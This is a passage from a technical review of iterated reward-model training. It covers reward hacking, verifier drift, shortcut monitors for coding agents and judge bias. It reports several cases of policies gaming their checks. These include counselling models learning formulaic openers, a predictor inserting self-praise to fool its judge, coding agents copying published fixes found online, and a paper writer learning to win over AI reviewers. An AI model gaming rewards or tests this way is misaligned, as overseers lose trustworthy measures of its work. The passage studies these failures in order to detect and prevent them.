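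During a round, the MMD first fell and then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. This is probably because the reward model's newest labels cover responses from the previous round's trained policy. A policy that restarts from the original model first moves towards responses like these, where the reward model has good training data, and then moves past them. The MMD rose this way in every round, but fastest in round one, when the labels covered only the original model's responses. Retraining moved the region in which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still leave that region.

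The MMD can miss errors in ranking because it compares two collections of scores without checking which response received which score. Suppose the gold model scores three answers to the train question −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and the proxy scores the same answers 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The proxy has the order exactly backwards, but the MMD is zero because the two collections are identical. The experiment also gives some reason for caution about the MMD, since reward models trained on only the latest labels had a consistently low MMD in the final round, but the policies trained on pooled labels earned higher gold scores.

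There is also no proof that the process settles down. Ideally, it would reach a reward model that stays the same after the policy trains against it and the labellers judge the new responses. Wolf and colleagues point to a known theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model, but it applies only if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different response the best one.

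### A labeller that never errs

Unlike any human labeller, the gold model in this study applies the same standard in round four as in round one, and its labels are correct by definition because the researchers also use it to measure success. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested what happens when a reward model becomes outdated and is then retrained on accurate labels. Nothing in their experiment could corrupt the labels themselves, as a critic can when it labels its own training data.

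Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments with people show how wide that gap can be. Their summarising models ended up mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some used copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

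The labellers' standard could also move. In an earlier version of the experiment, they rated responses from 1 to 10, and their ratings tended to drift as they got used to the changing policy's output. Asking for comparisons avoids that problem, but the labels still depend on what labellers are asked to choose. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and then pick the more harmful of two. The model learned from this data what to avoid, but very little about what a good reply to a difficult request looks like. At an earlier stage, many of their policies answered any expression of displeasure by recommending therapy. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, so the researchers trained on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, which partly fixed the problem. They planned to ask future crowdworkers for the best response instead.

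## Does updating the reward model during policy training stop the policy from exploiting it?

Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward model only between rounds, so the policy trained against a fixed reward model for 6,000 steps at a time. That was long enough for the policy to start producing responses that the latest labels didn't cover. Several later systems update the reward model, or the rules around it, while the policy is still training.

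Updating the reward model on pairs drawn from the policy's current responses can help because this keeps its training data close to the text it has to score, even as that text changes.

Each update may also make the reward model agree more with the judge that labelled the new preference pairs. If both make the same mistake, the reward looks normal and nothing in the training loop detects the error. With frequent updates, the reward model could also learn to penalise the policy's latest exploit but stop penalising an earlier one.

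### Updating at every step with known answers

The strongest evidence for joint updating comes from mathematics tasks. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy and a reward model together, updating both at every step.

They began with a weakness of rule-based checkers. Math-Verify is a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one. On a set of 1,098 solutions, 549 of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It missed more than a third of the correct solutions, largely because it couldn't read answers in unexpected formats. Its rejections were therefore much less reliable than its acceptances.

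The reward model is more flexible. It has 1.5 billion parameters, takes the problem, the known answer and the response as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scores.
2. The method picks one response at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. This becomes the accepted response.
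3. A language model rewrites that response so that its reasoning ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify still accepts the result. The rewritten version becomes the rejected response.
4. The reward model trains on the pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If a problem yields no valid pair, the reward model skips it.

A copy of the policy's starting model does the rewriting, so no stronger model contributes to the labels. The outside evidence is the known answer, which Math-Verify uses to choose the accepted response and to confirm that the rejected one is wrong. Math-Verify is less reliable when it marks an answer wrong than when it marks one right, so some rejected responses may be correct. This risk is probably small, because Math-Verify had already parsed the answer in the original version.

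On the train question, the accepted response might be three tidy lines ending in 90 minutes, and the rejected one the same three lines altered to end in 70. They are equally tidy, so the reward model can't use tidiness to separate them and has to rely on the answer. This may be why the updates worked even though the rejected responses weren't the policy's own exploits, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

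Hong and colleagues trained two small models for ten passes through 10,000 problems. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 74.10% | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Math-Verify alone | 76.44% | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.78% | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Updated reward model | 77.02% | 58.05% | 34.88% |

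With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Its final reported accuracy is 29.70%, which suggests that the fall continued. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The paper reports an average of 38.91% over five benchmarks for the policy trained with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than the reported average suggests.

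Updating the reward model clearly prevented this collapse. But training on Math-Verify's verdicts, without a reward model, also avoided the collapse and came within half a point of the same accuracy on MATH500. The known answers therefore seem to account for most of the benefit. A developer who has them gains little from adding a reward model, at least on problems whose answers a program can usually read.

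The reward model was 89.4% accurate on a public test of answer checking before the policy trained, and it stayed close to 89.7% through all the updates. So the fixed and updated versions were almost equally accurate on that test, even though the policy exploited only the fixed one.

### Retraining once on known exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that retraining the reward model on known exploits did not stop the policy from exploiting it. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on tasks without known answers, either replying to patients as a clinical counsellor or writing short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from about 30,000 preference examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

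When the policy trained against a fixed reward model, its reward kept climbing, but its score on MindEval peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. MindEval is a benchmark in which a model judge scores counselling conversations from 1 to 6. The share of the policy's replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the story-writing task, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

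A separate language model read samples of the policy's responses during training and listed behaviours that the reward model seemed to score too highly. For counselling, the list reached 20 items, including asking several questions at once, explaining a technique at length, and restating the patient's words before getting to the point.

The researchers then tried to train the reward model to stop rewarding these behaviours. In each new pair, the accepted reply showed none of the listed behaviours and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one of the behaviours. They added these pairs, about 15,000 in total, to the original data and trained a new reward model on the combined set. They then trained a policy against it from the beginning.

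MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one, a difference too small to indicate that the model had become better or worse.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found in the new run as mostly different from the first set. Some look like overcorrection, with replies as short as "Night." and "Talk soon.", whereas the first set was largely about long-windedness. But at least five of the 15 new exploits closely match earlier ones, and one, "Stacked multi-part questions", has the same title in both sets. Retraining seems to have moved the policy towards new exploits without fully removing the old ones.

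### Why retraining worked in one study and failed in the other

The two studies differ in several ways, including when they updated the reward model. Hong and colleagues updated theirs at every step, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs once and then froze it. Retraining once is close to a single round of iterated RLHF, and Wolf and colleagues found some over-optimisation even after four rounds with accurate labels. The difference in timing alone would therefore lead us to expect roughly the counselling result.

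The two studies also labelled their data differently. In *Cooper*, a program compared each accepted answer with the known one. In the counselling study, the old reward model helped to choose the accepted replies, and no psychologist checked the new pairs. Any exploit that the old model scored highly and that wasn't yet on the list could therefore enter the training set marked as good. Retraining would then pass some of the old model's errors on to the new one, which is what critics of joint updating fear.

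A reward model that is given the correct answer has a much narrower task than one that must recognise good counselling, because a reply can sound helpful in far more ways than a final answer can match a correct answer of 90 minutes.

Label quality seems to matter most, although no experiment varies these factors one at a time. The policy trained safely against Math-Verify, which never changed, and this suggests that frequent updating is not the most important factor. Frequent updates may still help when labels are imperfect. CoVerRL, which took its labels from majority votes, did much better with an updated verifier than with a frozen one.

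### Changing the criteria while the policy trains

Instead of changing the reward model's weights, developers can leave it alone and change the rules around it. Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, does this by subtracting penalties from the reward model's score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties in force at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but opens with filler, asks two questions at once and lectures the patient. The three penalties reduce its reward to 0.1, so a plain reply with a score of 0.9 now gets a higher reward.

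Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's latest responses. It looks for bad habits in those that scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces these. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the habit in responses to at least two prompts. The method drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer show the habit. This runs in the background, so policy training doesn't have to wait.

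The table gives results for both tasks. Story quality is a score out of 100 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

| | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Even at step 200, the policy trained with penalties scored higher on both tasks than the ordinary policy's best checkpoint, so stopping the ordinary run early wouldn't have closed the gap. Penalties also helped when used with the retrained reward model.

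GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. When two other models rated the same counselling conversations, the gaps were at least as large. But all the judges were language models, and they may mark down formulaic writing that patients wouldn't mind. Baldo and colleagues also note that their method can penalise a habit only after the policy has begun to show it.

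In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) allow more of the scoring to change. Their system can revise the criteria, how each one produces a score, and the formula that combines the scores. They argue that a new criterion may have little effect if the scoring method stays the same. Suppose a policy starts inventing statistics. A judge can add "claims have support" to its criteria and still give the response a high overall score because everything else about it is good. A fixed deduction for each invented figure would be harder to offset.

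Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and how each part of the reward system scored them. It then diagnoses a fault and proposes several repairs. The method tests each repair on the same stored responses and adopts one only if it fixes the targeted cases, doesn't change the scores of sound responses, and still separates good responses from bad ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on writing and on roleplay. Three model judges rated the results. A separate audit counted known kinds of exploit, using categories that were not given to GPT-5.4 during training.

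| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing exploit rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| General criteria plus new ones from current responses | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

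The writing gains are small, but the roleplay score rose by nearly five points, while every other method in the table slightly lowered it.

One ablation is evidence for joint updating. The researchers took the final reward system from an EvoRS run, with every repair in place, and used it unchanged from the first step of a new run. Roleplay quality reached 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the system evolved. Allowing only the criteria to change gave 61.2. The final rules were evidently not better for all purposes. Some may address faults that an early policy doesn't yet have, and so do little to separate its good responses from its bad ones. A fixed system also gives the policy 120 uninterrupted steps to find the system's weaknesses.

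*EvoRS* relies on outside judgement from two other models. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter policy, and Qwen3.5-27B, which applies the criteria, is also larger than the policy. The results therefore don't show that a policy and a critic of equal ability could limit exploitation in the same way.

### Does every verifier wear out?

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, generalizes this pattern, arguing that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve. The argument is that every test, rubric or reward model only approximates what a person wants. People can't fully specify what they want in advance, and often notice an omission only when they see a response that exploits it. Training then rewards the policy for finding such omissions, so a verifier that was good enough for a weak policy will fail against a stronger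 one.

They add that current verifiers each have a weakness. Software tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges cover more of it but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers have good coverage and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to label training data at scale.

Their best evidence comes from coding agents, which fix bugs in real software projects and earn a reward when the project's tests pass. Some agents learned to find the published fix online instead of working it out. Agents retrieved a fix this way in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of attempts overall.

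The team added a monitor that reads a record of all the agent's actions and reduces the reward for known shortcuts. After each interval of training, another agent reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the two below it.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
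| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The agent passed fewer tests with the monitor than without it, but it had 50% more passes in which no shortcut was detected.

The same monitor supplied the training penalty and defined a clean pass, so a pass that used a shortcut it couldn't detect would count as clean. The experiment also compared a regularly updated monitor only with no monitor. Testing a monitor that kept its original list would show how much the updates contributed. Without that comparison, the experiment is stronger evidence for monitoring than for the claim that monitors must keep being updated. The researchers leave a full loop, in which the evaluator trains alongside the agent, to future work.

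*Cooper* contains a partial counterexample to the general claim. Accuracy rose steadily over ten passes through the data when the policy was trained against Math-Verify, a fixed verifier. The coding tests were also fixed, but the agents got around them. The difference is probably that a model writing out a mathematics solution can't look up the answer or edit the checker, whereas a coding agent can search the web and change files. A fixed verifier may stay reliable for a long time if the policy has few ways to pass it except by doing the task well.

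Changing the kind of evidence a verifier uses can be an alternative to updating the verifier. In a web design example from *The Verification Horizon*, a judge read an agent's code and looked at screenshots, and the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge instead used a recording of a program clicking through the finished page, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

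Another Qwen project used a similar defence against flattery. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent acts, such as the output of a terminal command. A model judge rated each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During training, the policy began to insert praise for its own work into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both tricks raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

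The team left the judge's weights unchanged and took three other measures. They removed everything except the prediction from the text they gave the judge. Where the output had only one correct form, they instructed the judge to require an exact match, so praise earned no points in those cases. For some of the data, they also ran a program that checked the prediction and returned either 0 or 25, the top of the judge's scale. They combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of nine to one.

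*Qwen-AgentWorld* credits these checks with limiting the exploit but gives no figures for its size before or after, so it is hard to tell which measure mattered. If the ratio is a weighting within each response's reward, the program's verdict alone is a weak deterrent. A wrong prediction would lower the reward by 2.5 points, and praise that raised the judge's score by three points would add 2.7. Rare checks worked much better for Rentschler and Roberts, but their logarithmic reward penalized each failure heavily. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, hiding the extra text and requiring exact matches may have contributed more.

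### Testing a new evaluator before it takes over

Revising a verifier can also make it worse. *The Verification Horizon* also tested five successive sets of instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects, measuring how often the agent's choice of the best project, out of up to four, matched the results of the projects' own tests. Agreement rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added more detailed rules. A loop that always installed the newest version would have lost most of the improvement. Similarly, removing EvoRS's step for rejecting unhelpful updates lowered its roleplay score by 1.8 points.

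*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds a system around such a test. The name combines the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code, with the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, in which species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system searches over the code and prompts that turn a language model, whose weights stay fixed, into an agent. It edits both the agents that do the work and the evaluators that judge them.

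The search is divided into epochs. Within each epoch, a single frozen evaluator judges every agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops candidate replacements for the evaluator and tests them on examples with known labels, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it beats it on those examples.

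The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so that a lucky run on a few examples isn't enough. If an evaluator gets $S$ labelled examples right and $F$ wrong, its estimate is the 5th percentile of a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution. Eight right out of ten gives an estimate of about 53%, while 80 out of 100 gives about 73%. Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a replacement can go wrong. If every measured accuracy $\hat Q$ is within $\eta$ of the true accuracy $Q$, and the new evaluator has the highest measured accuracy, then

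$$Q(e_{\mathrm{new}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(e_{\mathrm{new}}) - \eta \;\ge\; \hat Q(e_{\mathrm{old}}) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(e_{\mathrm{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If measurements are accurate to within three points, a new evaluator can be at most six points worse than the old one on the labelled examples. This guarantee applies only to examples of that kind.

After replacing an evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them. This solves the problem *PEBBLE* had with its stored rewards, with less computation than rescoring everything. In a control run without erasure, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

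In coding, the system added an evolving code reviewer to ordinary software tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, while an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. With only 28 held-out tasks, that is a gap of two tasks. On another benchmark, with 166 held-out tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a gap of three tasks. The baseline search had no reviewer at all, so these comparisons don't separate the benefit of adding a reviewer from the benefit of updating it.

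Proof writing has no automatic check, so the search relied on an evolving grader. This grader matched human grades better than the fixed graders it was compared with. The proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing hand-designed system, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.4. When the scoring left out the grader from the agent's own search, the order reversed, with the agent at 4.03 and the existing system at 4.08.

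The scientific-paper experiment had the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret. With about the same amount of search, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers from the co-evolved writer and 21.8% from the baseline writer. Without the one reviewer that came from the co-evolved system, the averages were 42.0% and 25.7%. Acceptance rates differed widely between reviewers, with one accepting 2% of the co-evolved writer's papers and another accepting 81%. No human reviewed the papers, so part of the gain may come from the writer getting better at getting AI reviewers to accept its papers, rather than from better papers.

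That experiment also showed that an evaluator can do well on labelled examples and still be easy to exploit on the writing it will judge. The labels were acceptance decisions on human-written papers, and a reviewer selected using those labels accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next generation of reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted around 30% of each kind of paper and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

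The new training signal lowers a paper's score for being AI-written, regardless of its quality. SPIN similarly labelled responses by their source, which failed once the policy's own responses became better than the reference answers. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human ones, and we can't tell from the labelled examples whether they are.

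## How can drift be measured while a loop is running?

Iacob and colleagues could test each new evaluator because they had labelled examples. Most signals a developer can watch during training are easier to obtain than labelled examples but less informative. The table lists seven signals, of which only the last two use information from outside the loop.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
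|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the policy is learning what the critic rewards | Whether the responses are better |
| KL divergence | How far the policy has moved from the reference model | Whether the move helped |
| Response length | A change of style, or responses hitting a length limit | Whether the extra text is useful |
| Spread of scores | Whether the critic still separates responses | Whether the critic or the responses changed |
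| Agreement between successive critics | Whether the critic has changed | Which version is right |
| Agreement with an independent critic | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |
| Success on held-out tasks | Whether the policy passes that test more often | Anything the test doesn't check |

### Signals from inside the loop

As in the loops that collapsed above, a training reward can rise while the policy gets much worse at its task. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer. This divergence is unsurprising because the reward ignored correctness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a more typical case from medical training.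 The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, so a developer who compared them at step 200 would have seen both improving. The gold score then began to fall from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept rising, to 72%.

KL divergence can stay tiny while a policy gets worse. At early checkpoints in the legal experiment, it was still below 0.01 when accuracy on 84 held-out questions had dropped from 50% to 33%. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can also fail if a reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are too common. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this may be more of a risk for future rewards than for current ones.

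Response length is easy to track but can be misread. In the legal experiment, the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250. The limit was 256 tokens, which probably cut off many of the answers because they came at the end of the response. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training score was about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The team suspected that the length limit was cutting responses short and doubled it, but the collapse happened again because the problem was in the reward.

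The spread of scores is also ambiguous. It can shrink because a judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale, as they did in Meta-Rewarding, or because the responses have become more alike. Rescoring a stored set of responses distinguishes these causes, because the responses stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues used MMD to compare proxy and gold scores, but this requires gold scores from outside the loop.

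Comparing successive critics on stored pairs shows whether the critic has changed. But a high consistency rate, a measure like the one *CREAM* uses, may only mean that both versions make the same mistakes.

Logging more of the loop's own data doesn't solve this problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Suppose a faulty checker accepts both "90 minutes" and "70 minutes" as answers to the train question. The log would contain the same prompts, responses, rewards and gradients whether the correct answer was 90 or 70. A monitor that uses only the log would therefore give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

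The proof assumes a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and a monitor with no other information about the task. The result therefore doesn't apply to a monitor that can do subtraction, which is a good reason to add an independent critic.

### How independent is an independent critic?

An independent critic can catch only the loop errors that it doesn't make itself. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve model judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People had marked the better response, or a tie, on each of five criteria.

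On average, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, and 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a problem for anyone who uses a judge to compare the latest policy with an early one, because later responses can easily be twice as long, as they were in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

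Judges also tended to favour responses from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more often a judge preferred these responses than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the remaining preference was between 5.2 and 11.0 points. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, which slightly disfavoured its own responses.

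Choosing a judge from another model family should reduce self-preference, but it does little about other shared errors. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than judges from different families. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46 and 0.28 respectively. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which contradicted the human label. In more than half of those cases, the person had marked a tie and the judges picked a winner. In a training loop, this would create a preference pair where the person had no preference. Some of the apparent errors may be human ones, since a single annotator labelled each comparison before a review.

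Reading the judges' explanations is a poor safeguard because a judge can argue coherently for a wrong verdict. In a sample of explanations for wrong verdicts, human readers could tell 87% of the time which verdict the judge had given. Only 2% of the explanations pointed to the correct verdict.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many fully independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth:

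$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges built from open-weight models it was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a nine-judge panel at 2.2 independent votes, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. No method of combining votes can detect an error that every judge makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

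Shared errors also distort the apparent trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models that are less accurate than they are, especially related ones, and underrate models that are more accurate. If a policy became more accurate than the independent critic during training, some of its real progress would therefore look like drift.

### Biases that survive correction

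Developers have tried to train known biases out of reward models, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including four of the strongest available, and found biases in all of them.

To test for length bias, they gave each reward model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was long. So an old and a new reward model could disagree more as a policy's responses got longer, even if the quality of the responses didn't change.

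Other biases were at least as serious. Adding an expression of doubt before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Rewards also correlated weakly with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models.

The researchers' remedy changes the reward model's internal representation of a response, $h$:

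$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For length, $p$ is the average difference between the representations of long and short correct answers, scaled to a unit vector. The formula removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$. This reduced the biases related to length and to expressions of doubt, and in several models the bias related to an answer's position in a list. It did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues class the style bias as similarly resistant.

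Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed between 69.3% and 70.1% throughout. General accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant while a specific bias changes a lot. An audit should include some pairs that isolate a suspected bias, such as an answer of "90 minutes" with no working against an answer of "70 minutes" with three tidy lines of working. The corrections also generally narrowed the gap between accepted and rejected scores, so a narrowing gap is not always a bad sign.

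### How many labels does an audit need?

Human labels are the most direct check on these biases, but they are expensive. Suppose a critic agrees with people on about 80% of pairs, and its developers want to detect a three-point fall between rounds. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. If they label a new random sample each round, they need roughly

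$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.32}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}800$$

pairs per round, where $p$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.03. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Testing only for a fall, and not for a change in either direction, would reduce the number to about 2,200.

PRIMEAPE's annotators took an average of 12 minutes per comparison and earned about $25 an hour. At that rate, 2,800 pairs would take 560 hours and cost $14,000 a round. The annotators also wrote reasons for each of five criteria, so giving a simple preference should take less time.

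The calculation assumes independent pairs. If each prompt supplies ten pairs and the critic's errors on them have a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 5,300. Developers also cannot have ten model judges label each of 280 pairs and count the votes as 2,800 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues pooled judges' votes this way, up to 28% of their comparisons appeared significant only because the test treated the votes as independent.

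Labelling one set of pairs and running every critic on it can require far fewer pairs than labelling a new set for each critic. Pairs that both critics get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison. Suppose only the old critic is right on 6.5% of pairs, and only the new critic is right on 3.5%. Accuracy has fallen by three points, and the critics differ on only 10% of pairs.

| Fall to detect | New pairs each round | Same pairs, 10% changed |
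|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,100 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 870 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 310 |

The saving from reuse depends on the two critics making mostly the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, 32% of pairs would change and reuse would save nothing. Successive critics usually share most of their training, so the saving is likely to be large.

Sahoo and Shenk used the same approach to compare their model before and after training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of the 320 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Almost any test would detect a drop that large, but slow drift is harder to detect. A critic that loses one point a round would probably pass every comparison with the previous round's critic, so developers should also compare it with the round-one critic to see the total loss.

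Stored pairs can reveal drift, but detecting exploitation requires labels on the policy's latest responses. Pairs of recent responses may be harder to judge, as they were for Bai and colleagues, so a fall in agreement on them doesn't prove that the critic has got worse. Stored pairs can also leak into training. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that training judges on PRIMEAPE would contaminate it as a test. A sensible audit would keep one fixed set of pairs and label a smaller sample of new ones each round.

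### Audits that correct a faulty verifier

Audit labels can also be used for training. Moya and colleagues tested this on the small model Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules and write out the resulting twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two, so copying it earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

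| | Accepted by verifier | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| All accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. The method uses these labels to estimate $h$, the direction of training that makes accepted errors more common, and then moves the model the other way. When it audits only a quarter of responses, each error it finds counts four times. Before applying the correction, it removes any part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the direction that increases acceptance:

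$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

Subtracting $v$ therefore leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, at least for a very small step. Because this verifier accepts every correct response, if accepted errors become less likely, correct responses must become more likely by the same amount. The projection made the model improve sooner, but subtracting $h$ without it still ended at 98.4% correct with full auditing. The labels seem to matter much more than the projection.

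Seventy-two audits were enough partly because more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. If only 1% had been wrong, 72 random audits would have had about an even chance of missing every error. The audits were also perfectly accurate, and the model could already solve some of the problems, so a real task would probably need many more labels.

### When the system can read its criteria

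Success on held-out tasks can mislead if the system knows how the evaluator will mark them. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop that never changed any model's weights. GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot, and after each batch of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for the next batch. In one version of the loop, Claude could read the benchmark's success criteria, including the code. In the other, it saw only whether each attempt had passed.

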